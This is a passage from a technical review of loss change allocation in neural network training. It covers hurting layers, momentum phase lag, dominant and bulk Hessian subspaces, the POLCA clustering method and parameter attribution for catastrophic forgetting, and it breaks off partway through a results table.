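Lan and colleagues also trained the ResNet on MNIST to test whether the photographs or the architecture caused the effect. Its last layer hurts there too, so the effect does not require photographs. The optimiser also matters, because AllCNN has a hurting layer when trained with SGD but none with Adam.

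They argue that mini-batch noise cannot explain a hurting layer. The mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so an average update should point downhill. But this leaves out curvature. For one weight with curvature h, under plain SGD:

average share = −ηg² + ½η²h(g² + s²)

If the noise is ten times the slope, the average share becomes positive once ηh exceeds about 0.02, a hundredth of the stability limit. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* for groups of directions on a quadratic loss. They show that noise lowers the largest learning rate at which movement along a group still reduces the loss on average.

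Still, noise and curvature could not make a layer hurt indefinitely if it did not interact with other layers. Its total share would equal the change in its own part of the loss, and that part would stop rising once the noise pushing weights uphill balanced the slope pulling them back. In ResNet-20, the first layer helped for a few hundred steps and then did steadily accumulating harm, which suggests that credit is moving between layers.

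### The phase-lag explanation

Lan and colleagues propose that the last layer oscillates slightly behind the others. Suppose a last-layer weight θ has the loss cθ²/2, where the other layers determine c. Four movements bring everything back to where it began:

| Movement | Change in loss | Who gets the share |
|---|---|---|
| θ rises from 0 to 1 while c is 2 | +1 | θ |
| c falls from 2 to 1 | −0.5 | Other layers |
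| θ returns to 0 | −0.5 | θ |
| c returns to 2 | 0 | Other layers |

The loss is unchanged, but θ has a share of +0.5 and the other layers have −0.5. θ moved up a steep slope in the loss, and the other layers flattened that slope before θ moved back down. Repeating the cycle adds the same amounts again, as with the closed loops discussed earlier.

Suppose two weights swing at the same frequency with amplitudes A and B, one lagging the other by an angle φ, and their off-diagonal Hessian entry is m. Each cycle then transfers πmAB sin φ from the leading weight's share of the loss change to the lagging weight's share. When mAB is positive, as it tends to be for weights that swing together along a sharp direction, the lagging weight hurts training. For small lags, the transfer is almost proportional to the lag.

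To test the explanation, Lan and colleagues varied the momentum of the last layer and kept it at 0.9 in the others. A momentum of n/(n + 1) gives the gradients in an update an average delay of n steps, and they tried every delay from nine steps down to zero. As the delay fell, the last layer went from hurting to helping strongly, and its total share changed almost linearly with the delay. Neighbouring layers helped less and eventually began to hurt, as one would expect if the last layer was now ahead of them.

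The straight line is less decisive than it seems, because changing the delay also changes the layer's effective learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, a momentum of n/(n + 1) multiplies the long-run effect of each gradient by n + 1, so reducing the delay from nine steps to zero makes the effective learning rate ten times smaller. A response that is linear in the delay is therefore also linear in the effective learning rate.

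Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of momentum's delay from that of step size. They cut the last layer's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and left its momentum at 0.9, which gives the same effective rate as a learning rate of 0.1 with zero momentum. The layer's share of the loss decrease was then close to zero, like a frozen layer's. With zero momentum at 0.1, the layer reduced the loss a lot. Since the long-run step size is the same in both cases, the delay is the likelier reason for the difference. A more direct test would vary the momentum and adjust the learning rate to keep the effective rate constant.

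### Freezing a hurting layer

If a layer raises the loss, it might seem that training would go better without its movements. Lan and colleagues tested this by freezing hurting layers at their random starting values, with three different results:

| Frozen layer | Its total share in a normal run | Final training loss when frozen |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of ResNet-20 | Positive | No better |
| Last layer of ResNet-20 | Positive | Lower |
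| Last layer of AllCNN | Positive | Higher |

Freezing a layer sets its share to zero, but it also changes the path of all the other parameters. If the layer's share was +0.2 nats, freezing it lowers the final loss only if the other layers' combined reduction shrinks by less than 0.2 nats. When the first layer of ResNet-20 was frozen, the other layers, especially the next two, reduced the loss less, which cancelled the gain. Freezing the first layer partway through training, when its running total was lowest, did not improve the loss either.

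Freezing the last layer of ResNet-20 also made the neighbouring layers reduce the loss less, but this effect was smaller than the loss increase that freezing avoided. Over ten runs, both training and test loss improved, with p-values below 0.001. Reducing that layer's learning rate to a tenth had a similar effect. In AllCNN, the last layer's movements evidently enabled the other layers to lower the loss by more than the movements themselves raised it.

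So a share records what happened along one path and does not predict what would happen if that path changed. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lan and colleagues' paper objected that an engineer cannot tell from a positive share whether to change the layer. Two reviewers also pointed out that earlier work had successfully frozen the last layer of a network. LCA offered a possible explanation for that success, but the AllCNN result means that LCA cannot be used to predict where freezing will work.

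A measure meant to guide changes to a network has to account for how the rest of the network would adjust. The contribution measure that Jin and colleagues use to widen networks does this approximately. A ResNet-18 grown this way reached 67.4% accuracy on the Tiny-ImageNet photographs, compared with 66.2% for the standard widths and 66.4% for a network grown at random. A simpler version of the measure that ignores curvature reached 67.5%, so the result is not strong evidence for the full calculation.

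### Skipping the updates that hurt

The same problem arises for individual parameters. A NeurIPS reviewer also objected that "helping" and "hurting" are short-sighted labels, because a movement that raises the loss now may allow a larger fall later. The reviewer suggested testing this by taking a step, finding the parameters that helped, undoing the step and repeating it with only those parameters.

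Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cautious Optimizers*, tried something similar, though not as a test of LCA. Their rule skips a parameter's update when it opposes the current mini-batch gradient and enlarges the remaining updates to compensate. In language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the rule lowered perplexity by between 0.1% and 1% after careful tuning of both versions. An image classifier improved more, from 72.1% to 73.5% accuracy.

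These modest gains do not settle the reviewer's question. The rule compares each update with a mini-batch gradient, so it can detect outdated momentum but not an error in that gradient. Under plain SGD it would skip nothing, even though nearly half the parameters might be increasing the loss. Liang and colleagues also caution that a better single step need not lead to a better training run, because the two optimisers reach different parts of the loss surface afterwards.

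Skipping updates can help even when they are chosen at random. Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, skipped each block of parameters with probability one half on every step and doubled the remaining updates. In a 130-million-parameter language model, this lowered perplexity from 22.64 to 21.81. Skipping individual parameters at random instead of blocks gave 21.73. They attribute the gain to an implicit penalty on movement in sharply curved directions. In their tests with Adam, the cautious rule lowered perplexity from 24.77 to 23.59 at 130 million parameters but raised it from 18.42 to 18.58 at 350 million. An experiment that skips hurting updates therefore needs a comparison run that skips the same number at random.

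Hurting movements can also be useful. Cohen and colleagues show that oscillation along the sharpest direction automatically reduces the sharpness, which keeps gradient descent from diverging. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the noisy movements of mini-batch SGD have a similar effect, even though movement in those directions doesn't meaningfully lower the loss. An optimiser that removed every uphill movement could lose this effect and end up in a region where it has to take smaller steps.

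### Peaks that coincide across layers

Lan and colleagues also compared when the three layers of MNIST–FC lowered the loss on each digit. For each layer and digit, they found the steps where the layer lowered that digit's loss by more than it did on the step before or the step after, and kept the 20 largest of these peaks. On average, all three layers peaked together on 9.4 steps per digit.

For comparison, they shifted each layer's peaks by a random amount, from two steps earlier to two steps later, which left an average of 0.4 coincidences. This average follows almost entirely from the original count of 9.4. Three layers receive the same shift one time in 25, which preserves all the coincidences, and 9.4/25 is about 0.4. Most other shifts break the alignment, partly because a layer cannot have peaks on two consecutive steps. The comparison shows that the peaks align to the exact step, but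 not how many coincidences unrelated layers would have.

A rough calculation suggests that there are still too many shared peaks to be chance. If each layer's 20 peaks fell at random within the same 100 steps, about 0.8 would coincide across all three layers. Peaks cannot be adjacent, so 20 of them need at least 39 steps, and even placing them at random within 40 steps would give only about five shared peaks. The pattern is looser in ResNet-20, where at least half the layers peaked together on an average of 5.8 of the first 400 steps per class.

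Large movements alone do not explain the peaks. Each step's movement is the same for every digit, but the peaks differ between digits. Zhou and colleagues add that the steps with the largest movements generally don't produce the largest falls in loss. The slopes for each digit also peak together across layers, but at different times from the shares, so both movement and slope seem to matter.

Much of the synchrony may come from the way networks compute gradients. Backpropagation passes errors from the output back through every layer. If the network is underestimating the probability of a 7 on many images, the gradients for that digit can become large in all layers at once. A mini-batch with unusually many 7s would then push all the layers toward a lower loss on 7s. Lan and colleagues also found that weights entering or leaving the same neuron have more closely correlated shares than a random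 baseline, and the gradients of these weights have a common factor in backpropagation.

Lan and colleagues suggest that transformers or recurrent networks might behave differently. For the digit classifier, comparing the peaks with the number of examples of each digit in the mini-batches would show how much of the synchrony comes from the data.

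## Splitting the loss change by direction instead of by parameter

All the measurements so far assign shares of the loss change to single weights or to groups of weights such as layers. But an optimiser moves many weights at once, and an important change may be spread so thinly over them that it doesn't show up in any single weight's share. One can instead split the loss change among directions in parameter space, each a fixed combination of weights.

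### The same change along new axes

Choose as many directions as there are parameters, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Such a set is called an orthonormal basis. Let Δ be the list of all the parameters' movements in one step and g the full gradient. For a direction u, the dot product u·g is the slope of the loss along u, and u·Δ is the distance moved along it. Then:

share of direction u in one step = (u·Δ) × average of (u·g) along the segment

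These shares add up to the change in loss because the dot product of two vectors is the same in any orthonormal basis. Ordinary LCA is the special case in which each direction changes only one weight.

Take the earlier step on the loss a² + ab + b², which moved a from 1 to 0.6 and b from 0 to −0.2. The shares of the two weights were −0.60 and −0.12. Along the Hessian's eigenvectors, the same step gives:

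| Direction | Slope | Movement | Slope × movement | Curvature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b rise together | 2.12 | −0.42 | −0.90 | +0.27 | −0.63 |
| a rises as b falls | 0.71 | −0.14 | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Sum | | | −1.00 | +0.28 | −0.72 |

The loss change along these axes has no interaction term to divide, which makes the eigenvectors an attractive basis. In a real network this holds only approximately, because the eigenvectors change along the training path.

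The directions must be at right angles for their shares to add up correctly. Using the a axis together with the direction in which both weights rise would give first-order products of −0.80 and −0.90, which add up to −1.70 instead of −1.00 because the two directions overlap. Keeping a running total for each direction also requires a fixed basis. If the basis changes at every step, each step's shares still add up, but a running total for "the first direction" combines shares from different directions.

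A complete basis for a network with 9.5 million parameters would take about 360 terabytes to store, unless it had some simple structure. Researchers therefore keep only a few dozen directions. The shares of these directions can add up to less than the real decrease in loss, or to more if the omitted directions raised the loss on balance. Subtracting the kept shares from the measured change in loss gives the combined share of the omitted directions.

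### The case for the sharpest directions

An obvious choice is to keep the directions with the highest curvature. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied classifiers of digits and photographs, including a ResNet-18. The classifiers' Hessians had a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there were classes, and many small ones. When the researchers relabelled the ten digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained.

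They then measured how much of the full gradient's squared length lay in the space spanned by these top directions. The fraction started small and quickly rose close to 1. The space changed little after about 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors within it sometimes rotated quickly. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors did not persist. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) confirms that the top space stabilizes and finds that this does not depend on the size of the updates.

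From this, Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that learning may happen mostly in the top directions. To first order, a gradient descent step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If nearly all of that length lies in ten directions, moving in those ten alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. They noted that this assumes the linear approximation holds, and that they had not trained a network with updates restricted to those directions.

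### Training with one part of the update removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) ran that test in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They call the space of the top directions the dominant subspace and everything at right angles to it the bulk. They trained three small networks with SGD: a fully connected one on 5,000 digits, a convolutional one on 5,000 photographs and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once the dominant part's share of the gradient's length, as a running average, exceeded 95%, they switched to a version of SGD that kept either only the dominant part of each update or only the bulk part. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

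With only the dominant part, the loss stopped falling and gradually rose, but with only the bulk part, it fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though most of every update was discarded. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn.

The alignment came from mini-batch noise. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to the full gradient, the dominant part of the gradient almost vanished immediately, and it returned as soon as they switched back. The two methods still followed nearly the same path. At the edge of stability, the alignment appears even without noise, because the weights oscillate along the sharp directions. The dominant part alone could not lower the loss in that case either.

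They explain this with a two-weight example, L = (1000x² + y²)/2. To imitate mini-batches, each step randomly adds 100xy to the loss or subtracts it, and the learning rate is 0.0001. The weight x quickly falls to the bottom of a steep valley, while y descends slowly along the floor. The noise keeps pushing x slightly up the valley's walls, which are so steep that the gradient there points almost entirely along x.

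The shares in this example show where the 2018 argument goes wrong. When y is 1, noise keeps x at a typical distance of 0.023 from the floor. The first-order approximation gives x an average share of −0.0527 per step and y a share of −0.0001, so x gets over 500 times as much credit. But the curvature term for x averages +0.0526, which cancels almost all of x's share and leaves about −0.00005. As in the earlier formula for a single noisy weight, noise averages out of the first-order term but not the curvature term.

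Even the accurate shares give x a third of the decrease in loss, because the noise in this example shrinks as y does. If y stopped moving, x's share would average zero. As with the frozen layers, a direction's share along the normal path does not predict how much the loss would fall if training moved only in that direction. The experiments with restricted updates measure that.

Momentum and Adam both seem to shift movement into the bulk. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate for each subspace, defined as the first-order decrease in loss due to movement in that subspace divided by the squared length of the gradient's component in it. For plain gradient descent, this equals the learning rate. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of training the transformer with the full gradient. The learning rate was 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

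| Optimiser | Dominant subspace | Bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.664 |

Momentum increases the long-run effect of a steady gradient tenfold, and the bulk gets most of that increase. In the dominant subspace, successive gradients often point in opposite directions, so momentum mostly cancels them. Across the experiments, faster training was associated with a higher rate in the bulk.

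### What later experiments changed

Several groups have repeated the main result. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained networks on four workers that averaged their parameters every five steps. Training stalled when they kept only the dominant part of the averaged update, but closely tracked the normal run when they kept only the bulk part.

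But sharp directions do help lower the loss at the very start of training, before the gradient has become mostly noise. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, varied when they made the switch. When they switched at step 30, training in the dominant subspace kept lowering the loss until about step 50, and did so faster than training in the bulk.

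Zakarin and Singh also found that training only in the bulk becomes unstable at larger learning rates. The sharpness keeps rising instead of levelling off, which fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that oscillation along sharp directions limits the sharpness. In one run at a learning rate of 0.05, with 20 directions removed from the start, test accuracy was 18%, compared with 40% for SGD. When they mixed the two parts in different proportions, larger bulk steps gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracy came from mixtures that favoured the dominant part. Their networks were small and trained on 5,000 images, so the test accuracy result may not hold for larger networks.

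Scaling the two parts differently can also speed up training. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each part of the update by its own factor in a small transformer. Changing the factor for the dominant part hardly affected how fast the loss fell, though large values caused spikes. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge. With the dominant part halved and the bulk part quadrupled, a ResNet-18 needed only 50 epochs (passes over the data) to match the test accuracy that its baseline reached in 200. With an estimate of the sharp directions that took less computation, language models of 72 and 134 million parameters trained about twice as fast as with AdamW.

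Saying that learning happens in the bulk is still imprecise, because the bulk contains nearly every direction. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), moving a trained classifier 20 steps through the bulk, a total distance of 2.0, changed the loss only from 0.5295 to 0.5293. A trained network has less left to learn, but the result also suggests that most bulk directions barely affect the loss, and the useful ones may be a small minority.

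The meaning of "bulk" also depends on which matrix defines it. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how strongly a change in the initial parameters affects the final ones. Its bulk consists of the directions in which such a change is almost the same after training. The network couldn't learn when training was restricted to a few hundred or even a thousand of these directions, and it needed around 4,000. The experiments with Hessian directions remove only a handful of directions and keep the rest, so the two results don't contradict each other.

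### POLCA: a curve for each example and direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues use Hessian eigenvectors to find abrupt improvements that the average loss hides, and to group the training examples that share them. Their method, Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), starts with the sharpest direction at an early checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, it adds the sharpest direction orthogonal to those already chosen. The basis therefore contains directions that were sharp at different times, and each is used for the whole run.

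The next step is to compute each example's share of the loss change along each direction. To first order, this share is the slope of the example's loss along the direction times the movement along it between two checkpoints. The movement is the same for every example, so shares for a given direction differ only because the slopes do.

The second-order term that Kangaslahti and colleagues add depends on the curvature of each example's loss along each direction, which would take a lot of computation. They estimate it by scaling the curvature λ of the average loss:

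second-order term ≈ ½λ(u·Δ)² × (change in the example's slope along u) / (change in the average slope along u)

The derivation assumes that the average loss and each example's loss have the same Hessian eigenvectors, which the paper says is "unlikely to be correct". The paper compares the estimate with the true value for 400 tokens (here, single output digits) and reports a root mean squared error of 0.145. That figure is hard to interpret without the typical size of the term. The check also covered only the first ten checkpoints and five directions.

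The formula is more complicated than it needs to be. If λ correctly predicts the change in the average slope, the denominator equals λ(u·Δ), and the term reduces to half the movement times the change in the example's slope. Adding the first-order share gives the movement times the mean of the starting and ending slopes, which is the trapezoid rule. Applying that rule directly would need neither the curvature nor the assumption about eigenvectors, and would avoid dividing by an average slope change that might be close to zero.

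Adding up the shares over time gives each example one curve per direction. The sharpest directions may mainly reflect oscillation, as Song and colleagues found, so Kangaslahti and colleagues discard any direction along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints. For each remaining direction, they discard every token whose own curve rose. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups curves of similar shape and sets aside outliers.

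### Finding the carry in addition

The first test used a three-layer, 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Getting a digit right sometimes requires carrying a 1 from the previous column. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 5,000 output digits along 50 directions and looked for the cluster with the largest proportion of carries.

They also counted clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning clusters whose curves had their sharpest bend, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. The table includes their comparisons with other kinds of curve and other bases.

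| Curves used for clustering | Highest proportion of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| LCA for 50 single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along POLCA's directions | 0.664 | 28.4% |
| POLCA, first-order | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, checkpoints shuffled when building the basis | 0.856 | 30.4% |

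If the digits are random, about half the sums in the tens and hundreds columns involve a carry, so 0.514 is the value expected from a cluster unrelated to carrying. The exact loss separated the four digit positions, which the network learns at different times, but only the split by direction separated carries almost cleanly.

The two columns of results seem to have different causes. Random directions found carries nearly as well as Hessian eigenvectors did, so the proportion of carries doesn't depend much on choosing sharp directions. Including the movement matters more, since using only squared slopes lowered the figure to 0.664. For hidden breakthroughs, the choice of directions matters more than the movement. Squared slopes along the Hessian eigenvectors found many of them, but random directions found very few.

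The comparison with LCA is less informative than it looks because it used only the 50 weights with the largest final values, out of more than 9 million, and a weight's size is a poor indicator of its share of the loss change. A random direction combines all the weights, so POLCA's advantage may come mostly from pooling many small shares. A fairer baseline would use the weights with the largest shares, or totals for layers and attention heads.

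The second-order term changes the curves very little. The appendix reports a cosine similarity of 0.00055 and a distance of 0.99987 between the first- and second-order curves, but it describes them as very similar, so the two numbers were probably swapped and the cosine similarity is 0.99987. Yet the proportion of clusters with hidden breakthroughs differs by nearly five percentage points, which suggests that the clustering is sensitive to tiny changes and that differences of this size between methods mean little.

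Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings to give the best results on this task, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The measure of breakthroughs sets no minimum size, so even a nearly flat curve has a "breakthrough" at its sharpest bend. As written, the formula also picks the point where a falling curve levels off, rather than where the fall begins. The low count for random directions is some evidence that the method doesn't find breakthroughs everywhere, but random directions may also oscillate less than sharp ones.

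### English text

The second test used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions, with 200 training steps between measurements. (They report adding one direction every 750 steps, which would take 22,500 steps, but list a run of only 14,000.)

They dropped four directions that raised the average loss. Of the other 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster, for example, consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. Many of these curves changed suddenly while the tokens' ordinary loss stayed smooth. When they clustered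 the ordinary loss, they found little besides the later parts of nouns that span several tokens.

The labels are weaker evidence than the carries, because nobody knew the right answer in advance. A program labelled each cluster with the parts of speech that covered 70% of its tokens or of the three tokens before them, and a person then refined the label by reading the ten most typical examples. Nouns and punctuation are common, so some random groups of tokens would probably get a simple label too. The paper doesn't report labels for random groups, or any results for random directions on English.

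The filtering also makes the clusters look tidier. On average, it removed 47% of the tokens from each direction in the arithmetic test and 53% in the English one. Kangaslahti and colleagues take this to mean that any one direction is irrelevant to many examples. But a rising curve means that movement along the direction hurt that example, which could be as informative as a falling curve. Removing the rising curves guarantees that every remaining token improves, and the remaining shares no longer add up to the total loss change, even for that direction.

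The paper does not report how much of the total loss change its 50 or 30 directions account for. It cites Gur-Ari and colleagues to support the claim that such a basis captures most of the movement, but they measured the gradient, and the movement can be mostly in other directions. Undoing the movement along a direction would be a more convincing test of whether that direction corresponds to a skill. If the skill is carrying digits, this should harm performance on sums with a carry more than on sums without one.

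Larger models would need fewer checkpoints and a basis that takes less compute. The paper's suggestion that such a basis would reduce cluster quality only slightly holds for the proportion of carries. But random directions, which took the least compute of the options it tested, lost nearly all the hidden breakthroughs. Using fewer checkpoints would also increase the errors from long segments.

### Choosing the directions with the largest shares

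One can also choose the directions that account for the most loss change, instead of choosing them by curvature. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* does this separately for each weight matrix to help explain why a learning rate tuned on a narrow network often works on a much wider one.

The paper works on its smoothed training path, where the first-order approximation is accurate. For a weight matrix with gradient G and movement D in one step, it forms the symmetric matrix

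S = ½(GᵀD + DᵀG)

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The eigenvalues of S add up to the first-order loss change due to that matrix. Each belongs to a direction u among the matrix's inputs and equals (Gu)·(Du), which is the share of all the parameter movements that change how the matrix responds to u. The method keeps the k eigenvalues of largest size and adds them up over all steps and matrices. The rest form a residual, so nothing goes missing from the first-order total.

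In Llama-style language models trained with Adam, the top 60 components per matrix accounted for most of the fall in loss. Their total contribution was nearly the same at every width, and the extra improvement in wider models came from the residual, especially later in training. The residual also varied little with the learning rate near its best value. This would explain why the best learning rate hardly changes with width, because the top components determine it and are already present in small models.

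Any method that picks the largest components again at every step will find some concentration. Sixty components are also nearly half of those in a matrix of width 128, but only 3% at width 2,048, the largest tested. The agreement across widths is more surprising than the concentration, though the paper describes its evidence as qualitative.

These findings are compatible with those of Song and colleagues. Smoothing removes much of the back-and-forth movement along sharp (high-curvature) directions, so the top components need not be the sharpest. Learning could still happen in relatively few directions other than the sharpest ones.

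The pattern depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, makes each matrix's update equally strong in all directions. With Muon, only about the first ten components stayed the same across widths, and the best learning rate shifted more. A simplified calculation without momentum shows why Muon spreads the loss decrease across more directions. Suppose a gradient matrix has strength 10 in one direction and strength 1 in each of 100 others. Under gradient descent, each direction's share of the decrease is proportional to its squared strength, so the strong direction gets half. Under Muon, the share is proportional to the strength, so the strong direction gets only 9%.

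Results with Dion, a similar optimiser that can limit how many directions it treats this way, complicate the explanation. Tightening the limit made the best learning rate more stable across widths, but the components still looked much like Muon's. The paper suggests that such optimisers may need a different kind of split.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* also divides the components by example, much as POLCA does. In a two-layer network of width 128 trained on CIFAR-10, the components were ranked by size, and the average rank of those that mattered was computed for each photograph. The mean over all photographs was about 13 out of 128. Photographs with the lowest averages were simple, such as plain images of aeroplanes. On the quarter of photographs with the lowest averages, a learning rate tuned on the narrow network worked almost perfectly for wider ones. On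 the 5% with the highest averages, the best learning rate fell as the network grew wider, so a rate tuned on a small model could be too high for someone who cares mainly about difficult cases.

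## Locating the parameters behind forgetting

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often becomes much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The path integral can show which parameters are responsible, because it can split a loss other than the one training minimises. One trains the network on task A, then on task B while integrating the gradient of A's loss along the path. Parameters with a positive share are those whose movement raised A's loss.

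Suppose the slope of A's loss with respect to a weight is +0.4 and the slope of B's is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient descent step on B raises the weight by 0.05. This lowers B's loss by about 0.025 nats and raises A's by about 0.02. If the two slopes had the same sign, the step would lower both losses.

Mini-batch noise is less of a problem here than in ordinary LCA. The movement depends on examples from B and the slope on examples from A, so their sampling errors are independent. Any mini-batch from A therefore serves as a fresh batch and avoids the bias that affects Synaptic Intelligence.

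Curvature still makes the first-order approximation inaccurate, and here the error hides forgetting. The slopes of A's loss are close to zero when training on A ends, so the approximation detects almost no forgetting in the first steps on B. If A's loss is 2w² and w moves from 0 to 1 in a single step, the approximation gives zero, but the loss rises by 2. If the same move is split into ten equal steps, the approximation gives 1.8. Where the loss curves upwards, the approximation overstates decreases in the loss and understates increases.

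### A small network in three settings

Wiewel and Yang applied this method to a network with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, followed by dense layers of 64, 32 and 10 units. They trained it with Adam for ten passes over the data on each task, and ran each of three settings ten times. They summed slope times movement over the steps. They proposed adding points between updates if the sum differed too much from the measured change in loss, but they give no figures for that check.

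| What changes | Tasks | Output layer | Forgetting | Dense layers' totals, from input to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Handwritten digits, then items of clothing | One per task | Least | Falling |
| The images | Digits with their pixels shuffled differently for each task | Shared | More | Falling |
| The classes | Two digits at a time | Shared | Most | Rising |

In all three settings, the dense layers raised the old loss more than the convolutional layers did, and biases contributed little. The weights of the second convolutional layer lowered the old loss on average, though this varied a lot between runs when the classes changed.

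The falling totals are unsurprising because the later layers are smaller. Averaged per neuron, the dense layers contributed about equally in the first two settings. This is odd for the first setting, where the digits have their own output layer, which has no role in learning clothing and should hardly change. When the classes changed, the contribution per neuron rose towards the output. The output layer has only 320 weights, compared with 100,352 in the first dense layer, so its larger total is a strong sign that the forgetting is concentrated there.

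A likely reason is that a network training only on 2s and 3s can lower its loss by making 0 and 1 less probable for every image, and the output layer can do this directly. Wiewel and Yang cite an earlier explanation, that similar-looking images produce larger gradients in the last layer. They say their experiments are too limited to support a general explanation, and that the results depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser.

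### Whether the last layers are always to blame

Layer-freezing experiments provide a separate check. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that freezing the layers closest to the output while training on a second task significantly improved accuracy on the first. Freezing the lowest layers hardly affected learning of the second task, which suggests that they needed little change. But *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) describes settings where the earlier layers cause the loss of performance and the deeper ones are general enough to serve both tasks. Wiewel and Yang's result for new classes therefore does not generalize to all settings.

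In language models, part of the forgetting can come from weights that the new data barely uses. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) studied output embeddings, the weights that score each possible next token. Freezing those with very small average squared gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, without making the model learn the new data any worse. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

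Adam probably contributes to this, because even a tiny gradient can produce a full-sized step. Raising the small constant in Adam's denominator for the output embeddings shrinks those steps. Raising the constant reduced forgetting by up to 74% where forgetting had been below 1.5 nats, but increased it by 22% in a case where it had been 3.1 nats.

### Freezing the parameters that hurt the old task

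If positive shares identify the parameters that cause forgetting, freezing those parameters should prevent it. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* on language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They sorted multiple-choice questions by whether a model already answered them correctly, then trained the model on the ones it got wrong. A parameter "conflicts" if its slopes for the two groups have opposite signs, which makes its first-order share of the change in loss on the already-correct questions positive.

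Between 47% and 58% of the parameters conflicted in the Qwen models, and between 54% and 76% in the Llama models. As in image classifiers, the number of conflicting parameters is a poor guide to the combined effect of all parameters. For the largest Qwen model on a set of commonsense questions, 51.6% of parameters helped the old answers, but the total harm from the rest was over a third larger than the total help.

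The researchers then trained only the parameters that did not conflict. On medical questions, ordinary training taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 191 new answers and made it forget 264 old ones, while the restricted training taught it 193 and made it forget none. Restricted training also caused no forgetting in the other tests of this kind, although the first-order argument guarantees this only for very small steps.

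These tests measured forgetting on the same questions that were used to choose which parameters to freeze. When Yang and colleagues gave the method only some of the old questions, the model still forgot 59% to 82% less than with ordinary training. These results are more encouraging than those from freezing hurting layers in image classifiers, perhaps because the method freezes individual parameters and directly checks the loss on the old questions.

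### Integrating along a line between two networks

Following the training path requires old-task gradients throughout training. A method from image restoration needs only two finished networks. In *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for which filters in a network remove blur and which remove noise. They trained a baseline network that only enlarges images, then fine-tuned a copy to also handle blur and noise.

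Xie and colleagues treat the straight line between the two networks as one long step. Each parameter's share is the difference between its two values times the loss's average slope with respect to that parameter along the line, and the shares add up to the difference in loss. The shares depend on which loss is used, so blurred and noisy images produce separate rankings, whereas a ranking by distance moved would be the same for both. To find filters specific to blur, they average the sizes of the shares over many blurred images and subtract the same average for noisy ones. After they reset the top 1% of filters, the network could no longer deblur images but could still remove noise.

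Xie and colleagues say the baseline should lack the ability in question, still output the same image content, and be close to the fine-tuned network. Otherwise the shares will include differences unrelated to blur.

Feng and colleagues use this integral to help a network learn several restoration tasks in sequence. Their baseline is the first task's network, retrained to reproduce its input. For each new task, they proceed as follows:

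1. Train the whole network on the new task for 1,000 steps.
2. Compute the shares between the baseline and this network, and add up their absolute values within each filter.
3. Select the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring filters in those layers, plus a few others that score well but look different from the ones already chosen.
4. Return all other weights to their earlier values and freeze them.
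5. Generate the chosen filters from a bank of filters saved from this and earlier tasks, training only the small matrices that combine them.

Their derivation swaps the endpoints of the line partway through, which flips the sign of the shares, but this is harmless because the scores use absolute values. Because of the absolute values, the scores also no longer add up to the difference in loss, and a filter whose large shares cancel out can rank near the top.

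Each task needs only 2% to 3% of the filters, and the network stores a separate version of them for every task. When an image arrives, a classifier predicts the task, with an average accuracy of 97%, and loads the matching filters.

The table shows results after training on rain, haze, snow and low light, in that order. Image quality is in decibels, averaged over the four tasks, and higher is better. LoRA is a standard way to adapt a network by training small added matrices.

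| Method | Average quality | Quality on rain, the first task | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 14.24 | 14.84 | None |
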